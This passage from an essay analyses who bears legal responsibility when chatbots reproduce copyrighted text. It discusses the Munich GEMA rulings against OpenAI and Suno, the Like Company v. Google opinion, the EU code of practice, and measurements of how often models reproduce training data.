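The court's reasons differ from those of Aerni and colleagues, who argue that copies are hard to recognise. Someone who asks for the lyrics of "Männer" and gets them can easily recognise the copy. The court relied instead on OpenAI's part in creating the risk. It came closest to the economic argument when it discussed the exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. OpenAI wanted the exception to cover memorised text. The court answered that the risk of memorisation comes entirely from the operators' side,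 and that extending the exception would leave authors to bear that risk alone.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA won a second case before the same chamber on July 31, 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose software generates recordings of songs. LG München I (2026) concerned the music, not the words, of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had copied the recordings from YouTube for training, bypassing a technical measure meant to prevent downloads.

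GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, the song's title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos", and entered 338 prompts in total for the six songs. Since Suno returns two recordings per prompt, this produced up to 676 recordings, from which GEMA chose the most striking one for each song.

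Suno objected that the prompts were responsible for the outputs. It said that full lyrics set the number of syllables and the stresses, and so largely determine the rhythm and the shape of the melody. GEMA replied that the words determine little beyond which syllables are stressed, and that ordinary users often paste in existing lyrics. Suno also pointed to its terms of use and to a filter that blocks copyrighted lyrics, but GEMA said these safeguards were not in place when it sued.

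The court held that the models had memorised the songs. It found, for example, that the melody of the first verse in the "Forever Young" recording differed from the original by a single note. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that the court found the similarities too extensive and specific to be coincidence. A melody that matches almost note for note is hard to explain by syllable counts, because lyrics and a genre don't determine the exact notes. Suno's argument does have some force, since lyrics and a genre narrow the range of likely tunes, and hundreds of attempts make a chance match more likely.

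The court repeated its earlier reasoning on responsibility. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), it held Suno responsible rather than the users because simple, open-ended prompts did not control the specific content of the recordings. GEMA had separately claimed that Suno infringed the right to make the songs available to the public, which applies when people can get a work at a time of their choosing. The court rejected that claim because some songs had taken up to 176 identical prompts to retrieve, but found that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public. This judgment was not yet final either in mid-August 2026.

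The court called prompts open-ended even when they included the full lyrics and title of "Forever Young", because the tune came from Suno's model. Users who type these in clearly know which song they have in mind, so the court seems to base responsibility on who supplied the copied material, and much less on whether the user was innocent.

### Asking for a song by name

On the view that users are responsible, the Munich cases are a poor basis for blaming the provider, because a person who asks for the lyrics of "Männer" wants those lyrics, and the request isn't innocent just because the prompt is simple.

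A person may want lyrics for lawful reasons. German law allows private individuals to make some copies for their own non-commercial use, but the court held that OpenAI couldn't rely on that exception because it is a company and copies on a large scale. A fan who reads the lyrics at home may therefore have done nothing wrong, even though the company that supplied them has infringed. If the fan prints the lyrics on T-shirts and sells them, the fan is responsible for that use, but OpenAI is still responsible for reproducing the lyrics in its answer.

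The objection does not apply to the tutorial, because the employee named no work. A court that holds the provider responsible for reproducing a song the user requested should find it easier to do so when the user didn't request a particular work. The Munich cases are not evidence of how often models reproduce works that users didn't request, since GEMA asked for every song by name.

### What the provider cannot know

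Those who hold users responsible point out that the provider also can't tell from a prompt whether the user's purpose is lawful. The Munich court made this harder for providers by refusing to let OpenAI rely on the right of quotation, reasoning that a model cannot pursue the purpose of quoting, such as commenting on a work. A critic might then quote a work lawfully while the provider infringes by supplying the quotation, which seems odd.

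The court answered that a provider can find out whether it has its own licence. It said that ordinary care includes checking one's right to use a protected work, and that OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking a licence. This answer is strong where one organisation can license a large catalogue. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Suno had not responded to repeated requests to license the songs. The answer is much weaker for the tutorial about server software, whose author probably belongs to no collecting society and has never thought of selling a licence for it.

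But a provider can recognise a match without knowing whether anyone has permission to use the text. It could tell the employee that a passage matches existing text and, if its records allow, name the page. The employee could then ask permission, link to the page or rewrite the section. The provider would be sharing information that only it has, while leaving the decision about publishing to the company, which alone knows the relevant facts.

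### The risk of blocking too much

The worry about overcautious tools is strongest if a provider must pay for every passage its model copies, because needless refusals mostly harm the user. Customers who are refused too often may switch to a competitor, which discourages overcaution somewhat, but less if every competitor faces the same rule.

The danger depends on how short a match can be and still count. The Munich court found that 15 words of "Männer" were original enough to be protected. A filter set to catch every 15-word match would also catch many quotations, proverbs and legal formulas. Software can measure the length of a match much more easily than its originality. Aerni and colleagues found that one of their 50-character matches was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", and they describe the line between common phrases and problematic copying as fuzzy and subjective.

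OpenAI told the court that a broad injunction might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, with serious losses for education, research and the economy. The court wasn't persuaded. It said that injunctions always cause hardship, that other companies offer similar models and that OpenAI could take a licence. Those points are reasonable for nine famous songs, but they don't show that a provider could handle the same duty for everything on the web. OpenAI's objection seems to me a good reason to limit a provider's duty to long or distinctive passages, and to let it warn users instead of blocking text where that would be enough. It's a weaker reason for having no duty, since authors would then bear the losses from copying if a provider did nothing.

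### Elaborate prompts

The Munich court said that control over a copy could pass to the user if the user provokes the output, which gives providers a possible defense. It did not say what counts as provocation. A plain question about a song does not count, and OpenAI's 13-part riddle presumably would, but most of the disputed prompts in other cases fall somewhere in between.

The New York Times pasted the opening of an article into OpenAI's model and received the rest. If the test is who supplied the copied words, OpenAI would be responsible for the continuation. The Suno judgment supports this test, because the court held the provider responsible for the tune even though the user had pasted in all the words. If the test is whether the user set out to obtain a copy, the newspaper looks more like it provoked the copying. But GEMA's lawyers also set out to obtain copies, and that did not count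 against them.

The provider's responsibility is less clear when a user deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards. The copied text still comes from the provider's training data, but the provider took precautions against reproducing it. Neither Munich case involved such a user. A court could reasonably hold the user responsible for the output, particularly if the safeguards stopped everyone else.

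Courts may also disagree about much milder prompts. The Delhi judge treated a request for someone's exact words as adversarial, while the Munich court considered a request for a song's lyrics simple. A provider operating in both countries could be held responsible in one for an answer that a court in the other would attribute to the user.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, the provider would still bear some responsibility even if a user had clearly provoked the output. The user would be responsible for the copy in the answer, but the court treated the lyrics memorised in the model as a separate infringement, which OpenAI had committed before anyone typed a prompt.

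## The case for dividing the duty by reasonable precautions

The Munich court based responsibility on control, so a provider with excellent safeguards would apparently still be responsible whenever its model reproduced a song. On a third view, each party must take the precautions it reasonably can, and is at fault only if it doesn't. The provider is responsible for a copied passage if its safeguards were inadequate, and the company that publishes the passage is responsible if it skipped a check it should have made.

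People already judge road accidents in a similar way. A garage has to fit brakes properly, and the driver still has to slow down in fog. If the garage does a bad job and the driver speeds, both are at fault.

In the tutorial case, the provider could remove duplicates from its training data and check its model's answers for long matches with that data. The firm behind the writing app could pass on any warning it received, and the company could search the web for a few of the tutorial's sentences before publishing. Aerni and colleagues also ask users and developers to take precautions, but they hold the provider responsible for any copying that remains. Under a divided duty, a provider that had taken reasonable precautions would not be at fault for that copying.

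### A summary about dolphins

The EU's highest court may soon adopt a version of this view in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, one of which published an article in July 2023 about a singer called Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that an unknown user later named the website and asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article, and a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Bonadio (2026) calls the summary accurate in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a journal article that acknowledges funding from Google, but the invented pool makes that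 hard to accept.

Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online services' use of their articles, and does not claim copyright in the article itself. The Hungarian court hearing the case referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), one was whether the provider is the one reproducing a publisher's text when a user's instruction prompts an answer that displays text partly identical to the publisher's website.

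Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court, delivered an opinion on November 3, 2026. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges decide. The opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges had only begun deliberating by then.

Szpunar would let chatbots repeat the facts in a news story. A chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it bypasses a barrier such as a paywall to reach the article, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably does not meet that test, as Rijo reports, so Like Company's own example may not help it much.

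The opinion also addresses Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to chatbots using them. Szpunar rejected this because, as Schrepel (2026) explains in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, so a website that blocks them may suffer in the search results. Blocking the bots is therefore a precaution that could lose a publisher many of its readers, and a duty limited to reasonable precautions would not require it.

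### Szpunar's test for providers

If a chatbot's answer does infringe, Advocate General Szpunar's opinion separately considers whether the provider is the one using the article. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not put appropriate measures in place to counter them credibly and effectively.

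A service that sold rewritten versions of newspaper articles to people who didn't want to pay for the newspaper would fall under the first part of the test. Its filters would make no difference, because its customers pay for the copying. A general chatbot that sometimes follows an article too closely would more naturally fall under the second part, where the outcome could depend on its safeguards.

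This wording closely resembles the Court's 2021 judgment in *YouTube and Cyando*, which joined two disputes about files uploaded by users. Insurance Journal (2020) describes them as a music producer's suit against YouTube over recordings uploaded in 2008, and a suit by the publisher Elsevier against Cyando over Elsevier works that users had uploaded to Cyando's file-hosting service. The Court held that running a platform does not by itself make the operator responsible for what users share. The operator becomes responsible if it knows, or ought to know, that users are generally sharing protected works illegally and fails to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Those measures must counter infringement "credibly and effectively", the phrase that reappears in Szpunar's test. The Court also treated a financial model that encourages illegal sharing as evidence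 against a platform.

The comparison with platforms is imperfect, because YouTube's users choose and upload the videos, while a chatbot's users typically supply only questions. EU law also has only a narrow exemption for companies that host other people's material. In July the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) said that, to qualify, a host must play a strictly technical, automated and passive role. A platform operator exceeds that role if it reviews a video channel's main theme and most viewed videos before signing a partnership with it. A chatbot provider is even less passive, because its own software writes the answer.

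The Munich court refused to treat OpenAI like a platform for much the same reason. But Szpunar's test would give a careful chatbot provider some of the leniency that platforms get. If the Court adopts it, a provider with good safeguards might avoid responsibility for an occasional copy, and OpenAI would presumably cite the ruling in its appeal against GEMA. The Munich appeal court could still distinguish the two cases, because GEMA's is about memorised lyrics under copyright law and the other is about news articles that a chatbot fetched from the web.

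### Does the test work for memorised text?

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views on them were provisional. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged the Court to be cautious with this case, partly because the Hungarian court had conflated chatbots, language models and search engines in its questions.

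Courthouse News reporter Eunseo Hong writes that Judge Spineanu-Matei asked Google's lawyers at the hearing whether they acknowledged a risk of memorisation. One replied that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but that there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles in this case.

Memorised copying does not meet the first part of Szpunar's test just because the risk of it is unavoidable. That part covers copying that is "inherent" in the business model, and chatbot companies do not sell accidental copies. The employee who asked for a tutorial would have preferred an original one. If an unavoidable technical risk were enough, every provider would be responsible for every memorised copy, however good its safeguards were. Song lyrics are a harder case, because some customers do want a chatbot to recite them, and a provider that advertised this would look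 much more like the service selling rewritten news.

The second part of the test carries over better, since a court can ask whether the provider took appropriate measures against any kind of copying. The measures would have to be different, though. When a chatbot fetches a page, the provider has the address and can obey a block on bots, link to the source or limit how much the answer quotes. For memorised text, the provider has to act during training or compare the chatbot's answers with an index of protected works. A publisher can block a bot to help keep an article out of future retrieved answers, but this doesn't affect a model that has already memorised the article.

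Szpunar would also generally require an article's form of expression to be *systematically* recognisable in a chatbot's answers before finding that the chatbot makes the article available to the public. A passage that appears once in several thousand requests would hardly meet that condition. The Munich court rejected GEMA's similar claim against Suno for much the same reason. Szpunar's account puts no such condition on the right to control reproduction, so that right would probably suit the author of a memorised page better. The tutorial's author would in any case have to rely on copyright and use the opinion by analogy, because a page about server software is not a press publication.

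### What the EU code asks of providers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice states more directly what providers should do about memorised text. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. General-purpose models are those that can do many tasks, such as the models behind well-known chatbots.

Signatories to the code's copyright chapter promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for an open-source model, to alert users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited. The commitment applies whether a provider uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company, so the provider in the tutorial case could not say that outputs were entirely the app developer's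 concern.

Authors also have a small role. Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and accept complaints about breaches of their copyright commitments. An author who found the copied tutorial could report it, and the provider could then no longer say it didn't know about the passage.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so neither company made a promise under the code about copied outputs.

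The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and following the code is one way to show that they do. A company that has not signed must show it by other means. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations, with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

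A copied paragraph does not necessarily breach the Act, which requires a policy but has no specific rule on memorised text. Even with these powers, the Commission might therefore struggle to fine a non-signatory merely because its model sometimes copies. It would have an easier case against a signatory that had promised safeguards and built none. Either way, the tutorial's author would receive no compensation and would still need to bring a copyright claim in a national court.

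### A worked example of joint care

The code says that safeguards should be proportionate, and Szpunar says that measures should be appropriate. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what those words might mean when both the provider and the publishing company can take precautions.

Suppose that one published answer in 10,000 contains a copied passage. The provider can run a filter that stops 80 percent of these copies and costs 2 cents per published answer, including the cost of filtering unpublished answers. The company can spend five minutes searching the web, which costs €3 in staff time and finds half of the copies that reach it. The best combination depends on how much harm a copy would do. The table gives the average cost per published answer in euros, which is the cost of the precautions plus the harm they fail to prevent.

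| Harm from one copy | No precautions | Filter only | Check only | Both | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 (a page on a small website) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3.10 | 3.04 | Filter only |
| €100,000 (a national advertising campaign) | 10.00 | 2.02 | 8.00 | 4.02 | Filter only |
| €500,000 (a textbook that must be reprinted) | 50.00 | 10.02 | 28.00 | 8.02 | Both |

For the small website, the provider should run its filter and the company should publish without checking, because a €3 search would reduce the expected harm by only a cent or two, or by 10 cents if there were no filter. For the textbook, the provider should run its filter and the company should also search. The filter reduces the expected harm from €50 to €10, and the €3 search then reduces it by another €5.

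In the advertising campaign, if the provider runs its filter, the remaining expected harm is €2 and a search by the company would prevent only €1 of that, so the search isn't worthwhile. If the provider has no filter, the same search would prevent €5 of expected harm, and the company should make it. With these figures, a search is worthwhile above €60,000 of harm without a filter and above €300,000 with one. A company therefore needs to know whether the provider filters, and how well, to work out its own duty.

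When the harm is below €250, the filter costs more than it saves, so no one needs to act. This is roughly the case when a model reproduces a few lines of standard configuration code. The company alone should act when its check costs almost nothing, as with the blogger who asked for a named poem and could simply not post it.

The rule about who pays affects whether the parties choose the precautions with the lowest total cost. In the textbook example, suppose the provider pays for a copy only if it ran no filter, and the company pays otherwise. The provider will spend 2 cents on the filter to avoid a large liability. The company then faces €10 of expected harm and will spend €3 on a search to halve it, so the total is €8.02, the lowest possible. If the provider always pays, the company has no reason to search and the total rises to €10.02. If the company always pays, the provider has no direct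 reason to filter and the total is €28. In *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973), the economist John Prather Brown analysed such rules and showed that a well-set standard of care can give both sides a reason to be careful. Szpunar's second condition has a similar form, because adequate measures would protect the provider from responsibility.

The example probably overstates the value of the company's check. It assumes that a web search finds half of the copies that the filter missed, but both are likely to miss the same things, such as lightly reworded passages. If the search found only a tenth of those copies, adding it to a filter would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least €1.5 million.

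### Are "appropriate measures" too vague?

A provider cannot tell from Szpunar's test how many copies its filter has to catch. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The 34 include the statement that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place. The code's standard of "appropriate and proportionate" is no more precise. Vague standards are common in law, and judges regularly decide whether a driver or a surgeon was careful enough. They can draw on long experience of driving and surgery when they do, but they have hardly any experience of what a careful model provider does.

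A provider that is unsure what the law requires may also block too much, just to be safe. The Advocate General in *YouTube and Cyando* warned in 2020 that direct liability could turn platforms into "judges of online legality" and lead them to remove lawful material, as Insurance Journal reported. A court can reduce this problem by including needless refusals in a measure's cost when it decides which measures are appropriate. In the worked example, the filter would cost more than 2 cents if it annoyed enough customers.

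A vague standard also puts authors at a disadvantage when the provider holds the evidence. The right standard depends on how often the model copies and how much the filter misses, and the provider can measure both far more easily than an author with one copied page. The best answer to the objection is probably to make the provider prove that its measures were adequate. Once an author showed the copy, the provider would have to produce its test results. The standard would still be vague at first, but judgments based on real figures would gradually clarify it, and a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date anyway.

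### Can each party blame the other?

If the tutorial's author complains, the company can say that the provider should have caught the passage. The provider can reply that a search would have found the original page, and both can blame the firm behind the writing app. The author may then spend years finding out which of them was responsible. Under the Munich court's approach, the author would know whom to sue.

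This objection is serious against a vague shared duty, but less so if each party has its own list of precautions. The provider has failed if it left out the filter, whether or not the company ran a search. If both failed, the law can let the author recover the full amount from either and leave the provider and the company to divide it, as many legal systems do when two careless people cause one injury.

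The case is harder when nobody was at fault: the provider ran a good filter, the company searched and found nothing, and the copy still went online. If people pay only when they are at fault, the author bears the whole loss despite having had the least power to prevent it. Supporters of divided duties could accept this result so that people can use the technology, or they could keep strict liability for whoever publishes the text, as American copyright law already does. Strict liability seems better because the company gained from the text and the author did not. The company would pay without being to blame, but it could try to insure against the risk or get an indemnity from its supplier.

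### A duty to check without the means

The remaining objection is that a user's share of the duty means little if the user can't check. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June a German court held Google liable for statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The court rejected Google's defence that "users can check for themselves". The case concerned false statements rather than private data, so it is only an analogy. The ruling was also a preliminary injunction from a regional court, and Google can appeal it, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*.

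Still, Google's defence was stronger there than it would be for memorised text, because AI Overviews come with links. Barely 1 percent of users click on one, according to studies mentioned by The Next Web, but the employee who received the tutorial had no link to click. A provider that doesn't show where its text came from can hardly argue that the user should have checked the source.

The objection shows that the user's duty should depend on what the provider supplies. If the provider gives no warning, the company owes a quick search at most, and the worked example suggests that it may not owe even that for an ordinary web page. If the provider flagged a passage as matching existing text and linked to that text, the company could compare the two in a minute, and it would clearly be at fault if it published the passage without looking.

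## How often ordinary prompts produce copied text

A company has little reason to search the web before publishing if models hardly ever copy. The two main measurements of how often they do are probably both accurate, though they seem to contradict each other because they measure very different things. Aerni and colleagues found that 7 to 15 percent of what popular chatbots wrote in reply to ordinary requests already existed word for word online. An expert witness for OpenAI searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations for newspaper articles and found 24 copies. That count supports the view that users are responsible, because it suggests that people rarely get a copy unless they try to.

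### A test with ordinary requests

Aerni and colleagues put together 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks that people might give a chatbot. Some tasks were creative, such as short stories and satire. Others were expository, such as tutorials, encyclopedia articles and answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The rest asked for argument or evaluation, such as film reviews and recommendation letters. The team sent the prompts to 11 models from 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

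None of these companies discloses its training data, so the researchers instead compared the answers with a 10-terabyte collection of public web text that ended in March 2022. For each character of an answer, their software found the longest string containing it that also appeared in the collection, and counted the character as overlapping if that string was at least 50 characters long, or about eight words. The researchers subtracted any matching text that was already in the prompt, such as a famous quotation. The overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters that overlap. A 2,000-character answer with four separate 50-character matches therefore has an overlap rate of 10 percent, even if each match comes from a different page.

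Google's Gemini models had the lowest average overlap, around 7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest, just over 15 percent. The researchers then ran the same analysis on about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Those conversations used older chatbots, but the overlap rates were similar, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the prompts the researchers chose.

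How much text models copy depends heavily on the task. Expository writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27 percent overlap, while half of the short stories written from Reddit prompts contained no 50-character match. An employee who asks for a server tutorial is therefore more likely to receive copied text, because tutorials are expository and often include code. Nearly all of the longest matches in each model's tutorials contained code or configuration files.

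Long copies were much rarer than short ones. Almost every answer contained a 30-character match, about 2.5 percent contained one of at least 100 characters (a longish sentence), and about 0.01 percent contained one of at least 1,000. The last figure is rough because it represents only about five of the roughly 50,000 answers in the experiment. In one of them, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text combined from several sources.

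### What a 50-character match shows

The overlap rate exaggerates copying in one respect, because many eight-word strings are stock phrases or quotations that anyone might use, and the rate counts them the same as distinctive ones. For example, GPT-4o wrote the distinctive string "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which Aerni and colleagues found on only a handful of web pages.

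In other respects, the rate is too low. The models had trained on web pages from after March 2022, and perhaps on sources that were never on the public web, so a passage copied from a 2023 blog post would count as original. The method also finds only exact matches. If a model copies a 90-character sentence but changes one word in the middle, the matching strings on either side are each shorter than 50 characters, so the whole sentence can count as original.

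One part of the experiment helps to separate memorisation from coincidence. The researchers asked for news articles about real events, some from before the models' training ended and some from after. A model cannot have memorised reports of the later events, but it can still use standard journalistic phrases. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so roughly half of the overlap in those articles seems to come from training on coverage of the events.

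The comparison with human writers also suggests that chance explains only part of the result. The researchers collected stories, explanations and film reviews that people had posted online after the models' training ended. The median overlap rate for the human texts was zero in all three categories, while the models' medians reached 7.5 percent. The average for human film reviews was still over 7 percent, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that overlapped almost completely with existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copied from other websites. The models instead tended to copy a little in many of their answers.

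An editor who is good at catching plagiarists may be poorly prepared to check a chatbot's writing. A plagiarized review is easy to confirm once someone finds the original, but a chatbot's answer may mix thirty new sentences with three copied from different pages.

### Checking against the actual training data

Some newer models have fully public training sets, so no stand-in is needed. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three of them: Comma, a version of Comma with further training on Danish text, and the much larger OLMo 3 32B. All three are base models, which continue whatever text they receive and have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

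The team prompted the models with everyday sentences written by volunteers and with sentences that resembled the training data but came from other sources. They removed any sentence that appeared in the training data, so that no prompt would accidentally give a model the start of a memorised passage. For comparison, they also prompted the models with the openings of training documents. They searched the whole training set for matches with the models' output of at least 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters.

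Everyday sentences led to a match of that length in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs, depending on the model and training set. The range was 1.4 to 2.8 percent for sentences that resembled the training data and 9.0 to 13.6 percent for real openings. Deliberate attempts produced more copying, as OpenAI would expect, but ordinary sentences still produced some. These rates are roughly in line with the 2.5 percent of answers in which Aerni and colleagues found a match of 100 characters or more, though the two teams used different models, prompts and thresholds.

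Running a prompt repeatedly raises the risk of getting copied text. When the team ran each prompt ten times, between 10.7 and 16.2 percent of the sentences resembling the training data led to a long match at least once. A user who keeps asking for a new version until one sounds right faces a similar risk, although they will publish only one of the results.

The models copied most often when they had little or nothing to respond to. With no prompt at all, 41.4 percent of OLMo 3's outputs contained a long match, mostly from coding exercises and other code. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way, but the result shows that a low rate for one kind of prompt doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their figures to finished assistants, because later training could make copying more or less common.

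### 24 copies in 20 million conversations

The largest counts of copying in real use come from the New York litigation. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI's expert searched them for the articles the news publishers are suing over. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, reports 24 instances of verbatim copying. OpenAI repeated the figure on October 23 when it opposed the publishers' motion for summary judgment, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

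That is 1.2 copies per million conversations. The publishers' experts reported similar or lower rates. In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) says its expert found 14 word-for-word or nearly word-for-word copies of text from their 212 books in the same 20 million conversations. It says the authors' side found 31 in a larger, partly overlapping sample. Microsoft reported 24 matches with the same books in 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*.

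| Whose count | Works searched for | Copies per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Articles of all the news publishers | 1.2 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | News articles | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis | News articles | 0.2 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 0.08 |
| The Intercept | News articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | 212 books | 0.7 |
| The book authors | 212 books | 0.3 |
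| Microsoft (Copilot) | 212 books | 2.9 |

If each publisher's expert looked only for that publisher's own articles, their rates can be added, which gives 1.4 per million. That is close to OpenAI's 1.2, even though the publishers had an incentive to find more. With only 24 copies, chance alone could have shifted the measured rate, but if the sample was random, the true rate would probably be between 0.8 and 1.8 per million.

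The copies were also short. In the news cases, the longest copies the experts identified were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 book copies OpenAI's expert found, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

OpenAI's expert also prompted the models on 710 randomly chosen articles from the case and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. Most real conversations have nothing to do with these articles, so the test was more likely to produce copying than ordinary use.

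Deliberate extraction shows that models retain more text than these counts suggest. The book authors' expert extracted a continuous 1,899-word passage from *A Game of Thrones*, though OpenAI points out that the effort took more than 5.3 million prompts across the books. According to OpenAI, the news publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of their clients' articles.

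### The dispute over the sample

The publishers argue that the 20 million conversations are poor evidence. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they became "unusable". They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying. The motion was still pending when the parties filed their September briefs, according to PPC Land.

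The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample also left out temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. These omissions matter only if the missing chats contained more copying than the others. That is plausible for deliberate copying, since someone using ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might prefer to leave no record. The employee with the server tutorial would have had no reason to delete anything, so the omissions probably distort the count of accidental copies less.

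Heavy redaction could be a bigger problem. If OpenAI removed a name from the middle of a copied sentence, a search for the exact sentence would miss it. This would affect news articles most, because they contain many names.

In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers' own expert had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of outputs in the logs contained relevant information, or 10 to 60 per million. "Relevant" presumably covers more than word-for-word copies. If the judge accepts every complaint about the sample, the true rate could be several times higher than OpenAI's figure and still be very low.

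### Why the two sets of figures differ

The court figures count conversations and the academic figures count characters or answers, so comparing them requires a common unit. OpenAI says the 20 million conversations contained 95 million ChatGPT answers, so the 24 copies amount to one in about four million answers. Aerni and colleagues found a match of at least 100 characters in about one answer in 40, a rate about 100,000 times higher.

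Much of the difference between the two sides' results comes from which texts each side searched for. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million articles. If an average article has 5,000 characters, they total about 54 gigabytes, or 1/200 of the 10-terabyte web collection. If models copied evenly from the whole web, searching for only these articles would find about 1/200 as many matches as searching for the whole collection.

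But models are most likely to repeat code, boilerplate and text that appears on many pages, and most of the articles are not like that. The Times published two-thirds of its articles in the case before 1981, as OpenAI points out, and few people ask a chatbot for anything close to a news report from 1975. The real effect of searching only for these articles is therefore probably much larger than 200.

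The count also depends on how long a match must be. Experts in a copyright case look for passages that could support a claim. If they had counted every 50-character match, common journalistic phrases alone would almost certainly have produced more than 24 matches in 95 million answers.

The products were also different. Aerni and colleagues mostly sent their prompts through developer interfaces, without the standing instructions that a consumer chatbot adds to each request. They found that such instructions reduced copying on average but did not eliminate long copies. OpenAI says it also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters some of their output, and that these measures are "highly effective". The count of 24 cannot confirm this, since the rate could be low because the safeguards caught thousands of copies or because hardly anyone prompted ChatGPT in a way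 that would have produced one.

Both sets of figures are somewhat out of date. The New York case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and Aerni and colleagues tested models from the same period. Larger models tend to memorise more, but providers have had two more years to improve their safeguards, so the rate for current chatbots could be higher or lower.

OpenAI's claim that copying is rare is therefore well supported for old news articles and bestselling novels in ChatGPT. It is much weaker for everything else on the web, including the copied tutorial, because nobody in the New York case searched for text such as server tutorials. A targeted search can miss much of the copying. When Barmina and colleagues prompted a model with the opening of a training document, it produced the true continuation only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of the time, but 9.0 to 13.6 percent of the outputs contained a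 long match. Most of these matches came from other documents, so a search for the original document would have missed them.

### Rare for a user, routine for a provider

Suppose a chatbot handles 500 million conversations a day. At 1.2 copies per million conversations, it would reproduce a passage from these news publishers 600 times a day, or about 220,000 times a year. A person who has ten conversations a day would receive one such copy every 230 years or so, on average.

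This weakens OpenAI's argument from rarity. Most users will never encounter copied text and have no chance to learn what it looks like, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to watch for it. A provider with 600 cases a day can study which texts its model copies and what kinds of request lead to copying. But rarity also limits the total harm, and therefore how much a provider should spend on preventing it, especially when most copies are only a sentence or two long.

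The circumstances of the copies support the user view better. In their opening reports, the experts identified 68 alleged copies of news articles across 108 million conversations, and OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. That is one side's assessment, and a user can recognise a source without having asked for a copy. But if it is roughly right, only five of the 68 resemble the tutorial case, where the user does not know that the text belongs to someone else.

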